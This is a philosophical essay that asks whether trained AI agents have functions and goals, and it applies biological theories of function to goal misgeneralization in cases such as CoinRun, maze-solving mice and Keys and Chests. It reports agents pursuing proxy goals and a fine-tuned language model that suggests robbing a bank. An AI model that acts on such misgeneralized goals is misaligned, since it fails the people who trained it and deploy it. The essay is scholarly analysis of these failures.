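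The CoinRun agent fits Shea's reason well, since its training taught it to reach the coin across many layouts. The case that reinforcement learning confers functions therefore looks fairly strong. To reject it, a defender of the etiological view would have to insist that functions require copying, and deny both that a trained policy can derive a function from its training algorithm and that learning from feedback is enough by itself.

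### Functions without goals

Butlin uses these ideas to describe any process of selection or learning that gives rise to functions. His scheme has five elements:

1. an entity with features that can persist or change
2. an environment
3. inputs from the environment to the entity
4. outputs from the entity that affect the environment
5. feedback that determines which features persist and which change

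For the CoinRun agent, these are the network with its dispositions, the game, the pixels, the moves and the reward. In natural selection, the entity is a whole population, its features are the traits of organisms, and the feedback is how many offspring those organisms have.

Butlin thinks that supervised learning, in which every training input comes with the correct output, also confers functions. His example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. The training algorithm compares each guess with the correct label and adjusts the weights. Pictures of pandas come to produce a characteristic pattern of activity in the network, and training tends to keep the weights that lead from this pattern to the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore has the function of classifying images. Butlin denies that it has any goals, and compares it to a heart, which has a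 function but is not an agent.

What AlexNet cannot learn is to produce an output for the sake of what it makes possible later. Its guess about one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and the feedback concerns only the current picture. Butlin contrasts this with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, the algorithm adjusts the estimate to reduce the error

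$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

where s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose an agent has to jump over a pit, which earns nothing, before it can take a coin worth 10. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half of the error. The first time the agent gets the coin, the estimate for taking it rises to 5. On the next attempt, the error for the jump is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for jumping rises to 2.25, even though jumping itself has never earned anything.

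Butlin holds that a system has goals when its learning is sensitive to how its outputs affect later inputs and tends to increase reward over a whole episode. By this test, the CoinRun agent has a goal. The agent at the fork has a function but no goal, because its choice does not change the situation it faces next. Such problems are called bandit problems, and Butlin says that systems for solving them are generally not agents.

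On Butlin's account, an agent's goals depend on its history and aim at greater reward. This makes them quite different from the behavioral objective that Langosco and colleagues infer from what an agent does now. Applied to CoinRun, his account implies that the agent still has the goal of earning reward while it runs past the coin. Its goal carries over to the new levels but its behaviour stops serving that goal, whereas the usual description is that the agent's capabilities carry over and its goal does not.

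Butlin accepts that systems with the same dispositions can differ in whether they are agents. He considers a network trained by supervised learning to imitate a reinforcement learning agent. The network might make exactly the same moves, but he does not count it as an agent, because its own training was never sensitive to what those moves make possible. If he is right, we cannot tell whether a network has a goal just by watching it play.

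### Does it matter that updates have a direction?

Pre-training a language model resembles training AlexNet. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and the algorithm compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights. Butlin concludes that a model with only this training has functions but no goals. To produce one token for the sake of later ones, it would need training in which its outputs affected its later inputs, and some way of evaluating whole sequences. Reinforcement learning on complete answers seems to provide both.

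Simon Goldstein and B.A. Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think that training a model to predict text can also select for other abilities that help with prediction. They discuss Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers could work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited that activity to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The training algorithm never scored the model on tracking the board, but tracking it helps to predict legal moves. On an etiological view, the tracking could therefore have its own function, as a heart valve does within the larger job of pumping.

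One objection to both kinds of training is that their updates have a direction, unlike random mutations. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that this difference doesn't matter, because either process gives us a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

This reply is a little hasty, because the direction of an update can come from two sources. At the fork, the agent picks a path by chance, and the reward determines whether that choice changes θ. Now suppose a supervised trainer gives the same network the label "right". The standard rule raises θ by the step size times 1 − p, so with a step size of 1, the probability of going right rises from 0.5 to 0.62, as before. But the label would have caused the same change if the network had gone left, and the network did not have to do anything that had consequences.

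The objection therefore has more force against supervised learning and pre-training than against reinforcement learning. But even in supervised learning, the weights' effects help explain why they last. As p approaches 1, the change 1 − p shrinks towards zero, so weights that produce the right answer stay as they are while weights that produce a wrong one keep changing. Whether to call this "selection" is partly a matter of taste.

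Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, extend the idea to learning from a prompt. They suggest that worked examples can give a model a function that lasts only until it finishes responding. This probably doesn't bring Gopher's question "What's 6?" within the gap reading, because nothing in Gopher's prompt responded to anything Gopher did. At best the finished dialogues worked like the labels in supervised learning, and it is a stretch to say that they kept a behaviour because of its effects.

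### What has the function?

If training confers functions, it must confer them on something. Goldstein and Levinstein refer to configurations of weights, while Butlin mentions both weight configurations and dispositions to behave in certain ways. Which of these has the function affects whether goal misgeneralization can be understood as a gap between a model's trained function and its present disposition.

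A complete configuration of weights is a poor candidate for having a function. In a typical network, almost every update changes a great many weights, so no configuration lasts long during training, and the last update creates the final one. That final configuration may never have produced a move before training ended, in which case its own past effects cannot explain why it exists. Treating each configuration as a slightly altered copy of the previous one would come close to Millikan's original requirement, but there would be only one line of descent, with no others competing against it.

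Dispositions are better candidates for having a function. A tendency to jump at the edge of a pit can survive thousands of updates while the weights behind it shift, and its effects can change the reward. A tendency doesn't have to be universal to have a function. Garson gives the example of the ruff, a bird in which about 1% of males look like females, and those males' unusual features still have functions. A tendency that an agent shows 62% of the time could have a function too.

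Training may explain more than natural selection does about why an individual has a trait. Garson suspects that selection can explain why stripes are common among zebras but not why any particular zebra has them. Training does explain why this particular network jumps at pits.

It is hard to say where one disposition ends and another begins. "Go right" and "go right when the coin is at the right-hand end" describe the same behaviour in every CoinRun training level. On the second, narrower description, training never kept a disposition to run past a misplaced coin. Doing so may be a by-product, like the noise of a heart, and so have no function to fail at. On the broader description, the agent in the test shows the same disposition that training kept, but in a place where it no longer does what it was kept for.

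There is some reason to accept the broad description, which the gap reading needs. A heart aboard a space station is still for pumping, although no ancestor's heart pumped there, because it is the same organ. Likewise, if the same process inside the network makes the agent go right wherever the coin is, dividing its behaviour into two dispositions seems artificial. If researchers found separate processes for the two situations, the narrow description would be more plausible.

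### After training stops

The CoinRun agent was no longer learning when researchers tested it with misplaced coins. On a purely historical view, its function still persisted, because freezing a network's weights does not alter its past. Garson holds that a trait's history determines its function, while its present dispositions determine whether it can perform that function. Butlin reaches a similar conclusion about agency. He argues that a trained system that can no longer learn is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. He rejects defining agents by their capacity to learn, which would mean that an agent stops being one as soon as engineers freeze its weights.

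But a purely historical view makes functions too hard to lose, as the emu's wings show. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a modern history theory, in which a trait's function depends on why selection has maintained it recently. Recency is now part of the standard view. In Garson's summary, a trait's function is whatever it was "selected for recently".

It isn't obvious what "recently" means for a network that no longer changes. Emus went through many generations in which flying ability did not matter, and a frozen network goes through nothing comparable. If we measured recency by the calendar, the CoinRun agent's function would expire on a hard drive, like milk, without any change in the agent or its circumstances. It makes more sense to count from the last time that feedback helped to keep the disposition. For a frozen network, that was during training. The two views then agree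 about the standard experiments, and if the CoinRun agent ever had the function of getting coins, it still had it in the test. (People may also choose which frozen models to keep and copy, which could add functions that depend on users.)

An agent's trained function and its present disposition can differ while it is still learning. In Tree Gridworld, from Shah and colleagues, the agent kept chopping at full speed until the forest was gone. Earlier feedback had reinforced this habit because it earned reward, but for a while the agent kept the habit in conditions where it earned almost none. This fits the reading of goal misgeneralization as a gap between function and disposition. The gap then closed because both changed. The agent learned to leave some trees standing, and as new feedback replaced the old, restraint acquired the function that constant chopping had lost, though there was no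 precise moment when this happened.

### Training in two stages

Most chatbots go through several kinds of training in sequence, and the fork can illustrate how this affects a function. After five rewarded steps to the right, the agent goes right 83% of the time. Suppose engineers then stop rewarding the coin on the right and put a gem worth 10 on the left. A step to the right now earns nothing, so it leaves θ unchanged. The first step to the left lowers θ by 0.83, and the probability of going right falls to 0.68. That probability falls to 0.52 after a second step to the left and to 0.39 after a third.

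After the first of these updates, the agent still goes right about two times in three. On the purely historical view, the function of this tendency is to get coins, because coins explain why the agent has it. On the modern-history view, the tendency is a leftover, since nothing in the second stage helped to keep it. Going left is acquiring the function of getting gems. The weight θ is now about 0.77. The coins explain why it is above zero and the gem explains why it is no higher, so it is hard to say what θ itself is for. This is another reason to assign functions to dispositions instead of weights.

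On the purely historical view, this agent has two conflicting functions. The philosopher Harriet Fagerberg objected to Garson's theory because it allows such conflicts, but Garson accepts them. He thinks the brain's reward system might have an evolved function of pursuing food and sex and a learned function of pursuing cocaine. He also points out that the traditional theory allows conflicts too, because selection among groups can work against selection among individuals. This defends the theory of function but doesn't help the gap reading much. Whichever way the agent turns at the fork, it fails to perform one of its functions, so we could no longer infer from a gap between function and disposition that anything had gone wrong.

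The modern-history view has a different problem with abilities that later training never uses. Suppose the agent also learned to jump over pits in the first stage, and the second stage has no pits. If only the second stage counts as recent, jumping has lost its function. Likewise, nearly all of a large model's abilities would lose their functions after a narrow round of fine-tuning, which is hard to believe. A better rule is to judge each disposition's function by the last training that tested it. Jumping then keeps its old function, but going right does not. This rule requires finding out which dispositions the later training tested, and when many dispositions share the same weights, training can also change dispositions it never tested.

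In language models, the later stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by criteria such as truthfulness, a second model learns to predict these rankings, and the training algorithm uses its predictions as the reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives a language model the function of producing factually correct statements. They call this an ultimate function, and next-token prediction the proximate function through which the model performs it. Pleasing the people who rank the answers is another candidate for the ultimate function.

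They describe the new function as adding to the old one. On the modern-history view, it is less clear that prediction remains a function, because this reward does not depend on which token came next in any real text. Developers often also penalize the model for moving too far from its pre-trained version. This gives many of the old outputs a recent reason to persist, but that reason is their resemblance to the earlier model's outputs, which is not quite the same as predicting text well.

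Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd to let a procedure as relatively minor as fine-tuning decide whether a model has states that are about the world. Large models get their impressive abilities mostly from pre-training, and GPT-3 improved on earlier fine-tuned models at a range of tasks before it was fine-tuned itself. The objection is about meaning, but one could similarly ask why training on some rankings of answers should do more to determine a model's function than pre-training on a vast amount of text.

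An etiological theory has a reasonable answer to this version of the doubt. A function explains why a model has one disposition instead of another, and a short round of training can determine which one it has, even when much longer training made both possible. Pre-training may explain why a chatbot can write both a true answer and a plausible false one, while the rankings explain why it usually writes the true one. This answer leaves Grindrod's own question open, since a model could have a function without any states that are about the world.

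Wang and colleagues' model, which suggested robbing a bank after being fine-tuned on wrong car advice, is a harder case. On the modern-history view, its answers about cars now have the function of being wrong, since the fine-tuning favoured wrong answers. But the fine-tuning included no questions about making money. If we date each disposition separately, the model's answers to those questions keep the function they had from its earlier training, presumably being helpful, and they now fail to perform it. So there is a gap here too, but it arose because further training changed the model's dispositions, whereas in CoinRun the agent stayed the same and the coin moved.

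## Which function did training select in the standard cases?

When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, whether it fails at its function depends on what that function is. At least three candidate functions fit its successful training runs equally well.

| Candidate function | Does the agent fulfil it in the test? | Is there a gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain reward | Mostly not, since it gets the 10 only if the coin lies in its path | Yes |
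| Touch the coin | Mostly not, for the same reason | Yes |
| Reach the right-hand end | Usually | No |

On the third description, the missed coins are not failures. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, make a similar point about a network that responds to photographs of stop signs. Tiny alterations to a photograph can stop the network from responding, but this is a mistake only if the network was a stop-sign detector in the first place. Otherwise, the altered photographs reveal which property it had been tracking.

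So we can't tell from the test behaviour which of the three candidates is right. We might be able to tell from the training history, if it shows which of them caused training to keep the behaviour.

### Round marbles and red marbles

In an earlier version of this argument, in the philosophy of biology, Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini claimed that when two traits always occur together in a population, there cannot be selection for one and not the other. Sober (2010) disputes this in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, arguing that "selection for" is a causal notion. He had already made this point in a reply to Fodor, *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008). By the definitions in that reply, there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than the alternatives in the population. There is selection of a trait if the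 organisms that have it do better on average, whatever the cause.

His illustration is a toy that sorts round and square marbles by dropping them onto a filter with round holes. All the round marbles happen to be red, and none of the square ones are. Every marble that gets through is therefore both round and red. There was selection for roundness but only selection of redness, because a green round marble would have gone through and a red square one would not.

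Fodor accepted this verdict about the toy because he thought the structure of the filter determined it. He doubted that the verdict would generalize to nature, where no single kind of mechanism does all the selecting. A trained network is closer to the toy in this respect, because people wrote the filter and can read it. The CoinRun program rewards touching the coin wherever the coin is. If a training level had put the coin halfway along, an agent would have earned 10 for touching it there and nothing for going on to the end wall without it.

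So arriving beside the end wall is like the colour of the marbles, because it accompanied the reward in every training level but didn't produce it. The same reasoning rules out a narrower candidate, that the function was to touch coins at the right-hand end, since the coin's position made no difference to whether touching it was rewarded. If that were the function, an agent in a level with the coin in the middle would have no chance to perform it, and so couldn't fail to.

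The wall was perhaps not quite as idle as redness, because the training algorithm also used the critic's estimates of future reward. In simplified form, the algorithm strengthens a step according to how much better it turned out than the critic expected:

$$\delta = R+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

Here V(s) is the critic's estimate in situation s, and the other symbols mean what they did in Q-learning. Suppose one step brings the end wall into view and raises the estimate from 6 to 9, with γ at 0.99. The step brings no reward, but δ is 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91, so training makes the step more likely. Langosco and colleagues found that after training, the critic gave a high value to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. If it already did so during training, the sight of the wall helped cause training to keep the steps that led there. But the sight of the wall had this effect only because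 rewards had followed it before. If the coins had stopped appearing beside the wall, the critic's estimate would have fallen and the effect would have disappeared.

### A chain with several functions

Moving right helped cause the reward, whereas arriving beside the wall mostly just accompanied it. Moving right brought the agent to the coin, touching the coin produced the reward, and the reward led the algorithm to strengthen the behaviour. Each step contributed to the behaviour being kept, so by Sober's definition training selected for moving right as well as for touching the coin. The third row of the table doesn't show this difference, since "reach the right-hand end" could refer to either the movement or the place.

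Biological functions often form chains too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Karen Neander's example of a gene that changed the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The new shape increased oxygen uptake, which let the antelope move to higher ground. The richer summer pasture there made it healthier, so it left more offspring. All these effects helped the gene spread, so it would be arbitrary to call one the function and the rest side effects. The trait therefore has both near functions, such as taking up oxygen, and more distant ones, such as improving the antelope's diet.

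A chain like this can break in the middle. If sheep have stripped the high pasture, the antelope's blood still takes up the extra oxygen and the antelope still climbs, but it goes hungry. The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed a real example, ocean bacteria with tiny internal magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and guide them down into the low-oxygen sediment that suits them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. Dretske worried that it was indeterminate whether the magnets were for indicating magnetic north or low oxygen, and therefore whether anything had gone wrong. If both are functions, we don't have to choose between them. The magnets still perform the near function, indicating magnetic north, but fail to perform the distant one, indicating low oxygen.

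The CoinRun agent is in the same position. Training selected both moving right and getting the coin, and the agent now does only the first, so it is partly correct to say that it still does what training selected and partly correct to deny it. A defender of the gap reading can accept both answers by giving up the phrase "the function". The third claim of the reading then becomes that the agent's disposition performs a near function, moving right, but no longer performs a more distant one, getting the coin.

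This claim is weaker than the original but more informative, because it locates the failure between moving right and touching the coin. It also separates goal misgeneralization from a failure of capability, since an agent that gets stuck against the first obstacle fails at moving right too.

The links are also ordered as means and ends. Neander uses this asymmetry in her theory of perception, where a visual system responds to light from an object as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Similarly, the agent moved right as a means of touching coins. This is some reason to judge the agent by whether it touches the coin, since moving right has a function only because of what it led to.

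The same reasoning also applies to touching the coin, which was itself a means to obtaining reward, and Butlin locates an agent's goal in that reward. But something's final effect is rarely a useful description of what it is for. Every trait that natural selection has kept ultimately contributes to survival and reproduction, so they don't tell us how a heart differs from a kidney. Likewise, obtaining reward doesn't tell us how agents trained by reinforcement learning differ, because it is the final effect for all of them.

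Judging an agent by reward alone also gives strange results. Engineers often stop computing the reward once training is over, so an agent that went on collecting every coin would then be failing at its function. An agent that exploited a bug to add 10 to its score, however, would be performing its function perfectly. Getting the coin is a better candidate for the function, because it is the last link in the chain that belongs to the game rather than to the training apparatus. But this choice depends on which link matters to us. We can learn the links and their order from the history of training, but not which one to use as the standard.

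### Responding to one thing for the sake of another

Neander argues that selection cannot favour a sensitivity that a system never had, which suggests a possible objection to judging the agent by the coin at all. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things and cannot detect nutrition, so it was not selected for responding to nutrition. By the same reasoning, if the CoinRun network made no use of the coin's pixels, training did not select it for responding to coins.

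In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron in its brain fires at red things and another at blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that triggers feeding. Eating red things nourishes the rat, so its brain keeps the first connection and loses the second. Suppose the rat then meets something red that it can't eat. On the usual view, activity in the surviving connection represents something edible, so the rat has made an error. On Neander's view, it represents something red, so there is no error. Both sides agree about what happened during selection and why, but they disagree about which part of that history determines what the rat's brain represents.

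This dispute matters less for the gap reading than it might seem to, because a function is an effect, and a behaviour can have an effect that nothing in the system detects. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which gain the ability to see red through a mutation. They enjoy seeing red, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to look at the sunrise or some red flowers. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. A kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one. It would eagerly approach a red flag even if the flag were in a crowd of snorf.

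Pietroski concludes that the kimu's inner state is about red, and that it is wildly revisionary to say it is about the absence of snorf. Even if he is right, natural selection kept the kimu's attraction to red because it took them away from snorf, and it no longer does so beside the flag. Similarly, the CoinRun agent can depart from the function of getting coins even if nothing inside it is about coins.

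### Yellow lines and surplus keys

The mouse that learned to reach a yellow diagonal line is a harder case. In the test it usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The two candidates, yellowness and line shape, were properties of the same object rather than links in a chain, and reaching that object earned the reward.

We know that a coin halfway along a CoinRun level would have earned a reward of 10, because the reward rule already covered it. But nobody had specified a reward for red lines or yellow gems, so we can't say whether a red line would have earned any reward during the mouse's training. The program presumably registered only that the mouse had reached its target, without checking colour or shape. If so, both properties were irrelevant to the reward, much like the redness of the marbles.

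Colour probably did make a difference inside the mouse's network, since its preference for the gem suggests that it had been steering mainly by colour. If it did so throughout training, then approaching yellow things was a near function that it still performs in the test. The more distant function was to reach the rewarded object, and it is unclear what that would be in a maze with only a gem and a red line. The training history alone gives no good reason to say that the mouse should have chosen the line. Its designers might have wanted it to collect lines, but then the choice would be wrong because of their intention, not because of the training history.

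Fodor had pressed a more extreme version of this worry, using properties that can never occur separately, such as having three sides and having three angles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if two such properties have the same causal powers, they are arguably one property, so there is nothing to separate. If their causal powers differ, selection can be for one and not the other. The yellow line fits the second case, since colour and shape have different causal powers, but it shows that this difference makes separate selection possible without guaranteeing it. A different reward rule could easily have separated colour from shape, but the one used apparently didn't.

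In Keys and Chests, the keys limit how many chests the agent can open for reward. If it collects k keys and can reach c chests, the most it can open is

$$\min(k,c)$$

In a training maze with two keys and four chests, each key lets the agent open one more chest. In a test maze with four keys and two chests, the agent can use only two of the keys. Training therefore selected for collecting keys as a means of opening chests.

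Picking up a key earns nothing, but credit for the later reward passes back to it, as it did to the jump over the pit in the Q-learning example. Unlike colour and shape, the key and the chest occur at different points in the sequence, and the key was clearly for the sake of the chest. When the agent gathers surplus keys before opening the last chest, it performs the near function (collecting keys) more than the distant one (opening chests) requires. This departs only partially from the distant function, since the agent usually opens the chests too, but Langosco and colleagues note that the detour would lower the agent's return if later rewards counted for less.

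When the agent chases the on-screen pictures of keys it already holds, it collects no keys and opens no chests, so it fails at both functions. Training kept the agent moving towards things that look like keys because doing so ended in picking up keys and opening chests. Describing the function as moving towards such things leaves out both results. That description would avoid a gap, but some description will always be close enough to the behaviour to make it a success.

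### A misplaced coin during training

All of this assumes that what happened in the training levels determines what counts as failure elsewhere. It isn't obvious why it should, and philosophers of mind have argued about a similar question since the 1980s. Suppose an inner state usually occurs when you see a dog, but a fox in poor light sets it off too. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that you made a mistake, but then we have to explain why it doesn't mean "dog or fox", which would make you right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces this "disjunction problem" to a 1984 paper by Fodor.

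Dretske had proposed an answer in 1981. While someone learns a concept, a teacher presents suitable examples and corrects the learner's responses until an inner state occurs only in the presence of things that fit the concept. What the state carries information about during this learning period determines its content. Later, other things can trigger the state, and those cases are errors. For the CoinRun agent, training would be the learning period. Running right led to coins during training, so running past coins in the test would count as an error.

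Fodor objected that this ignores what would have happened if a fox had appeared during the lessons. It would have set off the same state, just as it did afterwards. So the state was tied to dogs or foxes even during the lessons, which merely happened to contain no foxes. *Naturalizing Semantics*, a discussion of both philosophers, also concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning does not show how error is possible.

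A misplaced coin can serve the same role as the fox, since the agent would presumably have run past one late in training too. So the objection seems right as a claim about the agent's disposition.

The objection is weaker against a claim about function, because it ignores how the mistake would have been corrected. A teacher would have told the learner that the fox was not a dog. Similarly, an agent that ran past a misplaced coin in training would have earned nothing when the critic had predicted a reward. If the critic's estimate was 9 and the attempt ended with no coin, δ would be 0 − 9 = −9, and training would have made the preceding steps less likely.

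Misplacing the coin in a small share of training levels can change what an agent learns, though one such level among a great many would hardly have mattered. Suppose 2% of levels have misplaced coins and an agent that only runs right touches half of those coins by accident. Over 1,000 levels, at ten points per coin, it misses ten coins and earns 9,900 points, while an agent that always gets the coin earns 10,000. The difference is only 1%, but when Langosco and colleagues misplaced the coin in 2% of training levels, the resulting agents pursued it far more reliably than agents trained with no misplaced coins.

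Fodor could reply that those are different agents, and that a correction the original agent never received cannot have shaped it. That is true, so the correction can't show that the original agent responds to coins. But it can show what the training process was sensitive to, just as the green round marble shows what the filter was sensitive to. We learn about the agent's disposition from what it would have done with a misplaced coin in training, and about its function from how training would have responded. In CoinRun, the agent would have run past the coin, and training would have discouraged it from doing so. For the yellow line, there is no answer to how training would have responded.

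Dretske later tried to make content more determinate by requiring that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. No fixed list of the nearer signals it relies on could then be the content in place of the thing itself. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is eventually complete. A frozen network stops learning when its training ends, so its list is complete from then on.

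Still, it matters how varied the list is. With the coin always at the end, every successful run involved moving right. If coins are scattered through the levels, some successful runs stop halfway or turn back, but all of them reach the coin. If an agent trained this way missed a coin, no one could defend the miss by saying that the agent moved in a direction that had always worked. However, varied training also makes agents less likely to miss the coin, so the gap tends to disappear where it would be hardest to dispute.

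The gap between trained function and present disposition does not always disappear. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position near the corner of the maze, training could favour mice that went to the cheese over mice that went to the corner, yet with small variations the mice still relied on location. This is probably the clearest departure from a selected function among the standard experiments, because training had begun to separate the cheese from the corner.

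## When a model fails in new conditions, has it malfunctioned?

We usually say that something has malfunctioned when it used to work and then stopped. The CoinRun agent seems to fit this description, since it used to get its coins and now runs past them, but the agent itself did not change. The researchers had frozen its weights, and a network with frozen weights gives the same input the same response (or the same odds for each response) every time.

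### One map, two sets of levels

Shah and colleagues describe training as choosing among the maps from inputs to outputs that a network could compute, one for each setting θ of its weights. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, may both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. The network's inductive biases and chance, including the random initial weights, determine which one training finds. The test then applies the same map to different inputs.

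For a model with memory, the input is its whole history of observations, so its behaviour can change during a game while its map from inputs to actions stays the same. The agent that followed the anti-expert could see its own penalties. Some maps would have made it stop following once the penalties began, but its own did not.

Training checks only part of the map. Let L(θ, x) be the loss in situation x, a number that is higher the worse the network does there, and let D(x) be how often x comes up in training. A training algorithm moves the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss, which it works out from the gradient

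$$\nabla_\theta \bar{L}(\theta)=\sum_x D(x)\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x)$$

If x never comes up, D(x) is zero and x adds nothing to the sum. No update ever depended on what the CoinRun agent would do about a coin halfway along a level. (In reinforcement learning, D also depends on the agent, since an agent that never turns back never finds out what was behind it.)

It doesn't follow that training leaves the agent's behaviour in such situations alone, because the same weights produce its behaviour everywhere. Suppose a very simple agent decides whether to go right by using two signals. The end wall is always to the right and gives a signal of 2. The coin gives a signal c, which is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. With a weight u for the wall and v for the coin, the probability of going right is

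$$p=\sigma(2u+cv)$$

where σ is the same S-shaped formula as for the agent at the fork. Both weights start at zero, so the agent goes right half the time. In training the coin is always to the right. Each rewarded step raises a weight in proportion to its signal, so u grows twice as fast as v. By the time v is 0.6, u is 1.2, and the agent goes right with probability σ(2.4 + 0.6), or 95%. If someone now puts the coin to the left, the probability is σ(2.4 − 0.6), or 86%. Before training it was 50%. The agent has learned to run away from misplaced coins without ever meeting one.

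If we swap the signal strengths, so that the coin's is 2 and the wall's is 1, the agent still goes right 95% of the time in training. But when the coin is to the left, it goes right only 14% of the time. The levels, rewards and training behaviour are the same as before the swap. The difference comes from the signal strengths, which here stand in for an inductive bias that no feedback ever tested. Training therefore shapes part of the map without checking it.

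This means that when an agent's disposition "diverges" from its function, the agent is the same but its relation to its surroundings has changed. New conditions may produce inputs from the unchecked region, such as a coin that the agent has left behind. Or familiar inputs may have new consequences. At the start of a game with the anti-expert, for example, the agent sees a bot setting off towards a sphere, much as it did in training, when it was rewarded for following the bot. Once the penalties mount up, the inputs become unfamiliar too.

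### When learning continues

A model that is still learning differs from a frozen one because its mapping from inputs to outputs changes. In Tree Gridworld, for example, the agent chopped down its whole forest while it was still learning. Shah and colleagues fit this case into their framework by counting everything the agent has experienced up to a given moment as its training data.

They also tracked the agent's disposition by measuring its "affinity" for trees, which is about 0 for an agent that moves at random and about 1 for one that greedily heads for trees. When the agent first became good at chopping, it had a clear affinity for trees even when only one to three were left. After the forest was gone, this affinity fell to nearly zero. By the end of training, when six to nine trees were usually standing, the agent showed almost no affinity for trees if there were six or fewer, but its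 affinity rose sharply at seven.

The agent's disposition therefore changed, but the most noticeable change was its recovery, which came after the failure. This case is slightly less clear than CoinRun because the agent was also getting better at chopping as the trees ran out.

### What past success depended on

We could describe the CoinRun agent in the test as defective, as sound but in the wrong conditions, or as successfully doing what it is for. The third description applies only if we count its near function, moving right, as its only function. To choose between the first two, we need to know what makes conditions wrong, because conditions can be unusual without being wrong.

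Millikan answers by appealing to Normal conditions, with a capital N, which are the circumstances that help explain how earlier things performed the function. They don't have to be common. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, repeats Millikan's example of sperm, which are there to fertilize eggs although most never do. Meeting an egg is a Normal condition for sperm, though a rare one, because it is part of how the successful ones fertilized eggs.

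A shift in the distribution of situations therefore need not disturb any Normal condition. If designers repaint the background of every level and the agent never used the background, nothing it relied on has changed. Moving the coin can disturb a Normal condition, because each time the agent got a coin, part of the explanation was that the coin lay where the agent was going anyway.

Normal conditions also depend on how the agent works, so a list of the training levels isn't enough to identify them. Of the two simple agents above, one got its training coins mostly by heading for the wall, and the other mostly by heading for the coin. The first needed the coin to be near the wall, while the second needed only to detect it. A misplaced coin is therefore abnormal for the first agent but not for the second, although both trained on the same levels.

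A list of Normal conditions can include too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to Millikan's theory of mental content that uses the example of a frog snapping at a fly. The snap benefits the frog only if the fly is not infected and no crow is nearby. If everything that has to go right is a Normal condition, then every failure happens in abnormal conditions, and calling it a mismatch is uninformative. It seems reasonable to include only the conditions that an explanation of success has to mention, though people will disagree about borderline cases.

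The coin's position is a clear case, like gravity in the frog example. Gravity never varied, and the frog's snap depended on it without the frog having to detect it. If a frog in orbit missed a fly for lack of gravity, we wouldn't conclude that anything was wrong with the frog.

Mismatch also occurs in failures other than goal misgeneralization, however. The agent that got stuck when researchers turned its view upside down was also in abnormal conditions, and it was no more defective than before. A failure can therefore be a mismatch whether or not the agent stays competent.

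### Glow-worms, moths and magnets

Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when an animal's response to a cue used to serve it well but now harms it, because the cue no longer indicates what it once did. Famous examples are turtle hatchlings that crawl towards street lights instead of the sea and male beetles that try to mate with beer bottles.

*A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) uses Millikan's ideas to classify cases like these. On this account, a mismatch is a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effects that natural selection favoured it for, or makes it worse at producing them. For example, before the industrial revolution, nearly all peppered moths in England were white with black spots, which hid them against lichen-covered trees. Factory pollution then killed the lichen and exposed the dark bark. The moths' wings developed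 as before but no longer hid them.

Other mismatches mislead the animal about what is in front of it. Many animals recognize mates or prey by a few stimuli, and Cofnas notes that exaggerated versions of these can provoke a stronger response than almost any natural object. A shiny bottle presumably does this to a beetle. The agent in Keys and Chests that chased pictures of keys it already had made a similar mistake, because the pictures looked like keys it could collect.

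In *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, Fagerberg and Garson discuss a case from Matthewson and Griffiths that illustrates how comparing conditions can provide evidence of a mismatch. Male European glow-worms find females by the light the females give off, and even quite dim artificial light makes males worse at this. If the males did equally badly in the dark, we would suspect a problem with their eyes, but because they do worse near a lamp, we suspect the artificial light.

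Researchers can make this comparison more exactly with a network than with a glow-worm, which ages between tests. They can return the agent, with exactly the same weights, to levels where the coin is at the end, and it will collect coins as well as it ever did.

The ocean bacteria that steer by tiny magnets are an even closer parallel. Magnetic north points downwards only in the northern hemisphere, and southern bacteria have their magnets the other way round. Cofnas explains that if someone moved a northern bacterium to the southern hemisphere, its magnets would lead it up towards oxygen-rich water. Swimming north led the bacterium to suitable water in only one hemisphere, much as moving right led to coins in only one set of levels.

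A mismatch does no harm unless the behaviour continues and has some drawback. Mice have ways of escaping from cats that are useless where there are no cats, but Cofnas points out that such places are good for mice. Likewise, the Monster Gridworld agent's shields became useless once the monsters were gone, but the harm came only from continuing to collect them.

### Where training differs from evolution

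In these cases, as in goal misgeneralization, selection or training favoured a response because it worked, and it worked because of some regularity in the surroundings. The response continued after the regularity ended.

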